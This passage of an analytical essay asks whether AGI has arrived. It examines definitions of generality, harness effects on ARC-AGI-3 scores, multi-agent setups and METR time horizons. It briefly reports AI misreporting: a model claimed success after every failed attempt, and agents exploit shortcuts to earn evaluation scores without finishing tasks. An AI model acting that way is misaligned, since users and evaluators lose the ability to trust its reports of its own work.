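| G.3 | Work in several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Work in most domains of human thought | |
| G.5 | Do every cognitive task that people do | |

The chess engine clearly belongs at G.1, and AlphaFold probably does too. An agent that could do everything software engineers do, and nothing else, would fit best at G.2, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call "task domain mastery". If the investors limited their argument to coding, that name would describe what they could still claim more accurately than AGI does. But the scale doesn't measure how much a domain contains, so an agent that could replace a whole software department would get the same grade as a self-driving car.

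The accountant is harder to place. G.1 and G.2 require mastery, whereas from G.3 upwards an agent only has to operate successfully. If passable work counts as success, she reaches G.4, because most adults can do most kinds of mental work passably, but if she needs mastery, she may not get past G.2. The grade therefore means little without a stated standard of performance, which is why Morris and colleagues rate performance separately in their own levels.

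Nobody reaches G.5, which supports using degrees. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) questions whether people are general at all, and recommends that AI specialise. But people can be much more general than a machine without being able to do everything. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, but can learn and solve far more kinds of problem than the chess computer Deep Blue.

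### The argument in *Nature*

The best-known academic case that AGI has arrived is about breadth across domains. In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence takes enough breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (doing well in them). It doesn't take perfection, mastery of everything or a human-like brain.
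2. We credit people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
3. Current language models behave in ways that would earn a person this credit. They meet the first two of the three tiers of evidence, lacking only revolutionary discoveries.

They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

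Chen and colleagues set no exact threshold for "enough" and rely on clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, even if it multiplies very fast. Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, a sympathetic blog post, highlights their question about which human a machine should match. No actual person would qualify as generally intelligent if the standard were a composite of the best experts in every field.

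Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that premise 1 can't distinguish intelligence from mimicry. Similarly, a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove he hasn't dug up pyrite. The objection is serious if the question is what goes on in a mind. It matters much less to the bakeries, which need correct tax returns whether or not mimicry produced them.

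A more practical problem is that premise 1 leaves out adaptability. The 500 programs behind one menu could have plenty of breadth and depth without it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term. Chen and colleagues complain that some sceptics always predict failure just beyond what machines have achieved, then retreat after each success. That may be a fair criticism, but it doesn't tell us how well models handle work unlike anything in their training.

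In a discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued against premise 2 with an old thought experiment. A machine that looked up its replies in a table listing a sensible reply to every possible message could converse as well as a person, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concluded that how a system produces its output is also relevant evidence. Similarly, a quick look is normally enough to recognise an apple, but a shopper who learns that someone has been making imitation fruit should look more closely.

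Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*. He says that we can explain language models' behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent, because we know they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. But no machine whose workings we fully understood could pass this test, since its mechanism would explain everything it did. People would fail too if scientists one day explained the brain completely. Maudlin's objection is better because he only asks us to count the mechanism as evidence.

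Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dispute premise 3, arguing that success on benchmarks doesn't show general intelligence. They describe a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when told the evidence was uncertain.

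Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour can hide very different ways of judging. But overconfidence is behaviour too, and a test that included the question "how sure are you?" would have revealed it. Like memorised benchmark questions, undetected overconfidence is a reason to improve the tests.

### From answering questions to doing a job

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is about models that answer questions. Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form their own goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user starts a task. They reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy", and compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine giving accurate answers but only when asked. Will Conner, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, thought this reply needed more argument, because he finds it plausible that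 general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and adapting to pursue them.

Whoever is right about intelligence, an oracle that only answers questions couldn't do the accountant's job, because it wouldn't mention the tax deadline unless someone asked. *Defining AI Agents* identifies five things that make a system more of an agent: interacting with an environment, learning and adapting, autonomy, pursuing goals, and staying consistent over time. Olympiads don't test most of these. Unlike Chen and colleagues, the AI writer Dan Shipper includes some of these abilities in his definition of AGI, which The AI Daily Brief presents in its podcast episode *Code AGI is Functional AGI (And It's Here)* (2026). He says AGI will have arrived when it makes economic sense to keep an agent running continuously, which requires the agent to set goals and learn between conversations.

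According to Johnson's account for the University of California, Chen and colleagues also object to demanding perfect reliability, because nobody demands it of people. They treat speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not part of its definition. This is consistent with their aim, but it means Sequoia's investors can't rely on their conclusion. The bakeries don't need a perfect payroll, but they need to know how often it will be wrong. Equally, an agent that got the payroll wrong every month would not refute Chen and colleagues.

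Duraisamy thinks talk of bare language models is out of date, because commercial products already include tools, memory and checks. If so, one could repeat the *Nature* argument for agents, but it would need a new third premise, based on evidence of finished work instead of conversations and exam results.

### Coding as a master skill

In January 2026 the host of The AI Daily Brief argued that coding is the one skill that can supply all the others. On this argument, most valuable work already involves a screen, a spreadsheet or a database, so software can in principle reach it. An agent that can program can write whatever software the work needs, run it, inspect the result and revise it until it meets the "acceptance criteria". If the agent lacks an ability, it can build a tool that provides it. The host calls this "instrumental generality" and concludes that AGI in code is more or less functional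 AGI. This goes further than the writer Sean Wang, whose prediction inspired the episode. Wang said that "code AGI" would capture 80% of the value of AGI in 20% of the time.

The argument works well for some of the accountant's tasks. Suppose she has to match 9,000 card payments to the tills in the three shops. An agent can write a program that pairs them by time and amount, lists whatever is left over and checks that the totals agree to the penny. It doesn't need special training in card payments. The accountant can say exactly what counts as finished, and a computer can check whether the work meets that standard.

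Even here, the task requires more than coding skill. The program has to account for refunds and the card company's fee, and a programmer wouldn't learn about either from programming alone, so people who write accounting software ask accountants. A model may have learned about fees in pre-training, but then its breadth comes partly from what it has read, and it applies that knowledge through coding.

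The argument also depends on treating work that involves a screen as if it happened entirely on the screen. A divorce lawyer may type all day, but her clients also pay her to notice when they are about to agree to something out of exhaustion. Similarly, some of what the accountant knows has never been written down, so it isn't in any database unless she enters it. She knows, for example, that the owner says "loan" when he takes money out for his daughter's rent, and that the flour bill is usually wrong in November.

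When the flour supplier threatens to stop deliveries over a late payment, the accountant rings him, and he agrees to wait because she has kept her word for eleven years. An agent could write a good email asking for more time, but the supplier would have less reason to trust it. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and doesn't operate mainly in isolated individuals. The bakeries do depend partly on what these people know about and have promised each other.

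The hardest case is when nobody knows what counts as success. If the owner asks whether he can afford a fourth shop, an agent can build a spreadsheet that projects his cash for three years. But he hasn't decided how much of his savings he is willing to lose, and part of the accountant's job is to make him think about it. There are no acceptance criteria yet, so the agent can't revise its work to meet them. It might help him find some by asking good questions, but that would be a conversational skill.

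These limits aren't fixed. An agent that read the bakeries' emails for a year might learn about the loans and the November bills, and the supplier might come to trust an agent that always paid when it said it would. But the agent would have learned these things from time spent in the business, not from better programming alone.

The podcast's host also raises the objection that success at coding may show "domain fit" instead of general intelligence, because code is easy to check, well documented and full of patterns. The host answers that serious coding requires abstraction, breaking problems into parts and finding errors, which are general reasoning skills. If the host is right, agents that get better at coding should also get better at very different kinds of work without extra training in them, which researchers could test.

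The programmer who declared in February that AGI had arrived heard the same objection. One commenter told him that he was using the models mostly in the area they were most designed for, and that they were far less competent elsewhere. Another had been trying to get a model to extract and reformat sections from books, but it failed to follow numbered instructions and reported success after every attempt.

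This second complaint weakens the master-skill argument more than the bakery examples do, because extracting and reformatting text is easy to specify and a program could do much of it. But the commenter was using a web interface, and others suggested that a coding agent with a better harness would handle the task. Nobody in the exchange compared the two, so the exchange shows only that regular users disagree about how far the ability extends.

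### Uneven ability

An agent that performed much worse outside coding would have uneven ability, meaning that it does well at some tasks but fails at others that people find no harder. Duraisamy calls such abilities "jagged" and believes that models already have a jagged form of general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls systems "strange" if they are superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. It criticises the usual sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence, which has no obvious place for such systems.

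Chen and colleagues point out that people also excel in some domains and fall short in others, and ask that machines be judged with the same flexibility. This is reasonable for differences between domains, since an accountant who can't draw is no worse at accounting. Unevenness within a domain is a bigger problem because it makes an average score misleading.

Suppose two agents each complete 80 out of 100 accounting tasks. The first fails at the 20 that accountants find hardest. The second completes several of those but fails at 20 tasks scattered through the list, including adding up a column in which one figure is in euros. A business can give the first agent routine work and keep the difficult jobs for its accountant. It has to check everything the second agent does, and may save no time. Anyone who claims that an agent is general within accounting should therefore report how its success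 rate varies with task difficulty, as well as how many tasks it completes.

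## Whether the model or the whole agent is being judged

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around a model) and 99.9% on the same games with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Sequoia Capital's claim is about agents, so help from the harness can count. But engineers could write so much of the harness for one task that the model has little left to do, and most of the credit would then belong to the engineers.

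### What each part of a harness adds

Suppose a theatre's booking program sometimes sells the same seat twice, and the manager asks an agent to find out why. The job takes hundreds of steps.

Current models usually write out private reasoning before they act, and a harness can keep or discard that text. For example, an agent debugging a booking program might work out that double bookings happen only when two customers pay within the same second. If the harness keeps this reasoning, the agent can go on to check how the program reserves a seat during payment. If the harness discards it, the record still shows that the agent ran a test, but the model has to work out again what the test was for.

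When the record of a job gets too long for the model, a simple harness deletes the oldest messages, which might include the manager's instruction not to touch live payments. Compaction keeps a summary instead, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the summary can leave out why an earlier repair failed. The agent may then try the same repair again. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can now also keep notes and search the earlier record.

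Code execution lets an agent test its guesses. To check whether a booking program can sell the same seat twice, the agent can simulate 10,000 pairs of customers and count how often both get the seat. Without code execution, the model can only read the program and predict what would happen. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a maze game, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle fights and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

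A main agent can also start sub-agents, each with its own record. One might read the payment code while another reads the seating plan. They return only their conclusions, so the main agent's record stays shorter than if it had read everything itself.

Without a checker, such as tests or a second model that reviews the work, an agent may stop too early. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, asked agents to rebuild whole programs from the documentation and a copy they could run, without access to the source code. On one hard task, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol declared itself finished when its program passed only 47% of the hidden tests. Adding a short instruction to try out all the original's functions first and check the new version against the results raised this to 75%.

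### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games that the foundation designed to be unlike existing games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and acts by pressing a few keys and sometimes clicking a mouse. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures so that general knowledge would help little. This fits Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

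The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, paying them at least $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed in full. So when it says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

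An AI's score depends on how few actions it uses. Its score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², where *a* is the number of actions it used and *h* is roughly the median number used by people who completed the level. If *h* is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for using fewer actions than *h*. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning between two moves without losing points, although this costs money.

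### Two scores for one model

The Standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, and carries only the model's visible notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also keeps the private reasoning and compacts long records. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The results on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation doesn't release, included these (costs are rounded):

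| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two famous scores come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 80 when both use low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. This is probably because Astra needs little reasoning per move once it can keep what it has already worked out, which would also explain why the adapter was cheaper.

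OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the 25 public games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score to 38.3% and cut the model's output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

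Low scores in the Standard harness are therefore hard to interpret. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize described how Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed the first level of a game with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then failed the second because it kept that theory. Opus may have been unable to learn. But if the harness discarded its reasoning, as it did Sol's, Opus would also have had trouble finding out where the theory went wrong.

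The harness doesn't fully explain Astra's higher scores, though. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3%, below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. Astra reached 99.9% with much the same features, on games that the foundation made harder than the public ones. Astra also scored far higher than Sol in the Standard harness, 62.7% to 7.8%.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

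ARC Prize accepts that Astra has surpassed people in action efficiency, but says this doesn't show that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and aren't as complex or open-ended as the real world. The foundation also said when it released the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This seems right. Astra has shown that it can adapt, unlike a chess engine, but adapting to small, tidy puzzles doesn't show that it can do any particular job.

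### Who gets the credit

TNW objects that "an assembled system" scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. The foundation's paper makes a related objection to harnesses designed for its games. People can write their own understanding of the games into the software, and the score then partly measures their intelligence. The paper gives the example of a harness from Duke University, one of several that researchers built around three public games. Its help was very erratic beyond the games its designers knew. It raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further game Opus scored 0% with or without it.

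The other side can reply that people also rely on notes, tools and colleagues, and that nobody tests an accountant by taking away her spreadsheet. OpenAI similarly argues that tests should use the settings it uses in its own products.

The human testers also remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. Astra could not do this in the Standard harness, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions in which people played. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with the notes it chooses to keep. That is a reasonable requirement for an AGI, but the testers did not have to meet it. However, the testers could not run programs and did not even have a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results with code execution as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

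### Where to draw the line

One possible rule is that a harness counts as part of the system if its makers built it once for all tasks, but not if they built it for the test. Under this rule, the Provider Adapter counts because OpenAI also uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex. The Duke harness doesn't count because it was built for the test. Astra's maze programs do, because Astra wrote them itself during the game.

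Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, shows how much the distinction matters. Rodionov ran an agent based on Codex, with the same code, instructions and tools throughout, on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, a set of mazes and some practical command-line tasks. A second agent was specific to ARC-AGI-3. It had no extra information about the rules, but its software sorted observations by level and attempt, made it keep a written description of the game and restarted levels it had lost. Together with OpenAI's figures, this gives five scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games:

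| Harness | Score | Built for the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% | No |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | No |
| Rodionov's general agent, two versions | 89.6% and 91.0% | No |
| Rodionov's specialised agent | 97.9% | Yes |

Most of the improvement came from general parts, and the specialised agent added only about seven points. It used about 45% more computation, which may account for some of that gain. The table is only a rough comparison because the runs differed in other ways. For example, Rodionov allowed up to 1,500 actions per level, whereas the foundation's official runs stop at five times the number of actions a human took. With GPT-5.5, a weaker model, the specialised agent's advantage was at least 18 points, so better models seem to need less tailoring.

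Even with the best model, tailoring helped the agent follow a simple rule. The general agent's instructions already said to restart a level only after losing it. When Rodionov had a script make this decision instead, the agent made up between a third and three-fifths of its deficit.

Rodionov's work also shows a difficulty with the rule. The better version of the general agent had an extra instruction to stop and report whenever it was unsure, which Rodionov developed by experimenting on ARC-AGI-3. The instruction could merely suit that test, even though it doesn't mention games, because anyone who tries enough instructions will eventually find one that happens to work. The remedy is to try the instruction on other tasks, where it raised the maze scores in seven of eight comparisons and made little difference to the command-line tasks. It therefore seems to be a general improvement, though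 a limited one.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, compared with the model's official 30.16%. The higher score appears to come from the public games, because Strands mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, and *Schema* (2026), another study of the benchmark, notes that the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't release the rest for general academic use. The official score comes from the harder semi-private games. The foundation never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard, and it has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

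The two numbers therefore aren't enough to tell how much the Strands harness adds. To measure that, someone would have to run Opus 5 on the same public games in the Standard harness. The toolkit counts under the rule because developers use it for many kinds of work. Any advice about the games would not count if it were written into the agent's instructions, and readers would have to check for it in the code Strands has published.

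The same rule applies at work. The theatre's engineers might build a refund workflow in which one program sorts emails into four kinds and looks up each booking, a model drafts the reply, and another program refers any refund over £200 to the manager. Even if this works very well, it is weak evidence that the agent could handle refunds by itself, because the engineers decided how to classify requests, what order to do things in and when to involve a person. If the theatre starts selling season tickets in instalments, the engineers may have to redesign the workflow, whereas a capable general agent could read the new policy and carry on.

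Giving the agent the policy doesn't count as human help, because a new employee would get it too. The agent gets human help when someone makes decisions for it that the employee would have to make herself. This includes correcting the agent during the job, which is part of the work of supervising it.

"All tasks" also has to mean all the tasks the claim covers. Codex is mainly a coding harness, so we can't assume it qualifies for a claim about office work in general. It clearly qualifies for a claim limited to coding, but a harness built to repair one theatre's booking program is too narrow even for that.

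### Whether several agents beat one

People work with colleagues, so a group of agents can count as one system if the arrangement is general. Codex and Claude Code meet this condition because the main agent decides when to start sub-agents and what to give them. But a group costs more to run than a single agent, so comparing the two is fair only if both get the same budget.

Lyu and colleagues found that on randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well. Sub-agents helped more on hard tasks. On the task where a single agent had stopped at 47%, they raised the score to 77%, but the short instruction to check more had already raised it to 75%. With a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% and sub-agents added two points. In runs of up to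 20 hours of agent time, groups sometimes scored higher than a single agent at equal cost, notably on a task where the single agent had put nearly all its code in one file.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, found that sub-agents had mixed results for three commercial coding agents. The agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) with sub-agents as without. Codex successfully built 15 of 26 code libraries with sub-agents and 9 without, but Claude Code's success rate at repairing existing programs fell from 83% to 59% when it used them.

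In one failed run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17 minutes it divided the commands among 20 sub-agents, then waited for all of them to finish, assuming each could take up to two hours. Only two reported back before time ran out. The main agent never combined or tested the work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason why one agent might do better than a group. A message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the answer than the material the first agent read. If a single agent can read all of that material and use it well, passing messages can lose information but can't add any. In their experiments on questions that require several facts, single agents matched or beat groups with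 the same reasoning budget, except when the budget was too small for any useful reasoning. Under the theory, groups could still do better when one agent can't make good use of a long or confusing record. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared 260 arrangements with matched computation, found that coordination was a particular burden in work with many tools, even though groups might seem likely to help there.

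Sub-agents may be more useful for saving money. *Delegent* (2026) describes a harness in which an expensive model leads the work and a much smaller one runs the sub-agents. On a coding benchmark, this cut the total cost per task to 38% without reducing the number of tasks solved.

Many older studies made groups look better by comparing them with a single attempt by one model. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies and found 123 such comparisons in which the group won. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the lone model could make several attempts and take the most common answer. The group wasn't ahead in 74% of the comparisons where the lone model either answered this way or had a budget matched to the group's. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the 74% figure probably overstates how often groups fail to help.

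Colleagues are useful partly because they know different things, but copies of one model that read the same files have little new information to exchange. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that communication can help if agents have different information, if something outside the group can check their answers, or if they run on different models that make different mistakes. Different information wasn't enough in one experiment, in which five copies of a small open model each received part of the evidence and debated the answer. They were right 18% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a single copy given all the evidence. The model dates from 2024, so current agents may be much better at combining information.

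## When an agent can be said to have solved a task

Sequoia Capital's recruiting agent found one candidate and drafted an email to her, and the investors treated the job as done. A founder who needed to hire someone might not consider it done. "Solved" can mean that an agent succeeds once, that it usually succeeds, that its work meets a professional standard, that it needs no supervision, or that it costs less than a person. An agent can meet some of these criteria without meeting them all.

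### Five verdicts on one timetable

Suppose a school's exams officer spends a day each term drawing up a timetable for mock exams in which no pupil has two papers at once. This term she gives the job to an agent, which returns a timetable without clashes. This shows that the agent can do the job, but she can't tell from one attempt whether it succeeded by luck.

To find out, she gives it the entry lists for the last 20 sets of mocks. It avoids clashes in 16 of them, so it usually succeeds. She then reads those 16 timetables as critically as she would read a colleague's work and rejects five, so only 11 of the 20 meet her standard. One of the rejected timetables gives some pupils four papers in a day, and another leaves a girl who is entitled to extra time with no break between chemistry and French.

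She had interrupted the agent in four of these 11 to point out that it was reading the wrong year's list, which leaves seven timetables it completed properly on its own. But she knows which seven only because she checked all 20, so she can't yet leave it unsupervised.

The agent's success rate is 80%, 55% or 35%, depending on what "solved" means. None of these rates determines whether the agent saves the school money, because an agent that often fails can still do so if its failures are quick to spot, and a flawless one can cost more than the officer.

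Li's *The AGI Question Nobody Is Asking Correctly* draws a similar distinction between Sequoia, which asks whether an agent can do the work, and Dan Shipper, who asks whether people can leave it running. Li concludes that they disagree about definitions rather than facts. But once each side has chosen a definition, tests can show whether agents meet it.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurements of agents concern how often they succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion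 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. One task, writing a program that matches payments made in different currencies and time zones, has a recorded human time of 23 hours 37 minutes, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

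An agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Human reviewers examine any runs in which the agent may have earned its score without completing the task. *Defining AI Agents* notes that agents often exploit such shortcuts and that evaluations seldom detect them.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to 16. The predicted success rate on a task of length *t* is

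*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵏ)

where *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* controls how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, *k* would be about 0.84, and Mythos would complete about 91% of one-hour tasks and 64% of eight-hour tasks. These percentages are illustrative, not METR's results. If the 50% horizon were 32 hours, they would be 89% and 69%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80% horizon as four hours, which would make them 94% and 67% with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

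The horizon shortens quickly as the required reliability rises. On the same curve, Mythos reaches 95% only on tasks of about half an hour and 99% on tasks of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there are no data at 95% or 99% and that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. He is right about the missing data, but the 80% figure is some evidence about reliability.

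The 80% horizon can stay flat while the 50% horizon rises. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. A month later, Sequoia acknowledged that agents could probably work reliably for about 30 minutes, which is much closer to the 80% horizon.

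An agent with a 50% success rate may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell the tasks it always completes from those it always fails would find the agent much more useful than a 50% success rate suggests.

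### Test tasks and real work

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find an agent's limit, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and the best models now fail too few of its tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

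In November METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, like METR's earlier headline figures, agents still fail half of such tasks.

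The update also shows how an agent can finish a task without meeting a professional standard. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

Most of METR's tasks are about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found that horizons grew similarly across domains but differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The school can therefore infer almost nothing about timetables from the 64% estimate for eight-hour tasks.

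METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with full instructions, clear criteria for success, and no need to deal with other people. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when software scores it.

METR times professionals who are new to each project, so an eight-hour task is one that a new hire could do in eight hours. Someone who knew the project might need far less time. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also criticises the sample of professionals as very small and biased. If these people were slower than typical professionals, every model's time horizon would be too long, but the growth from one model to the next would look much the same.

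Agents perform worse in companies' own records of their work than on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October agents completed on their own 46% of the company's research tasks that take two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. The Mythos curve would predict between 64% and 76% for the longer group. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for researchers setting unclear or impossible tasks.

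Part of the gap comes from how success is defined. OpenAI counts the tasks an agent finishes on its own, so a job that needed one small correction may count as a failure even if the agent saved hours. Familiarity with the field also matters. Naam notes that an expert might do one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer, which would reduce Mythos's 80% horizon from three hours to about 19 minutes. But for the latest models, he finds that an 80% horizon extrapolated from general benchmark scores is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure. A tenfold difference from familiarity can't explain all of that, although the extrapolation is itself uncertain.

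### How errors compound

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *s*, and any error ruins the result, the whole job succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would therefore complete about 36% of 20-step jobs (0.95²⁰). Li uses the same arithmetic to support AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that an agent's usefulness depends on "nines of reliability", such as 99% or 99.9%. To complete 90% of 20-step jobs, an agent would need to succeed at about 99.5% of steps.

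Agents that catch their own errors do better. If an agent repairs four out of five mistakes before they do any harm, only 1% of its steps go wrong for good, and it completes 82% of 20-step jobs instead of 36%. For example, if the timetable agent puts history and geography in the same session, it can run a program that lists clashes, find 11 pupils on the list and move one of the papers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

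METR's measurements don't fit the model of independent, fatal errors either. If every hour carried the same risk of making the agent fail, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of just over five hours, but Mythos's is about three. Its success rate drops sooner than the model predicts, and the fitted curve then falls more slowly than predicted beyond 16 hours. This is probably because some tasks are too hard for an agent whatever their length, while on others it can recover from its mistakes.

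But an agent can correct an error only if something reveals it. If the timetable agent misreads the rule on extra time and writes a program that checks the timetable against the same misreading, the timetable will pass despite the error.

The agent must also be able to undo the mistake. Witkin quotes METR acknowledging that very few of its tasks penalize a single error, so agents can usually try something else. An agent in real use that emails the wrong timetable to 900 families may notice the error within a minute and still be too late to undo it.

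### The cost of delegating

If the agent can't catch every error, the officer has to look for the ones it misses. Whether delegating saves money depends on how much her search costs and how many errors she finds.

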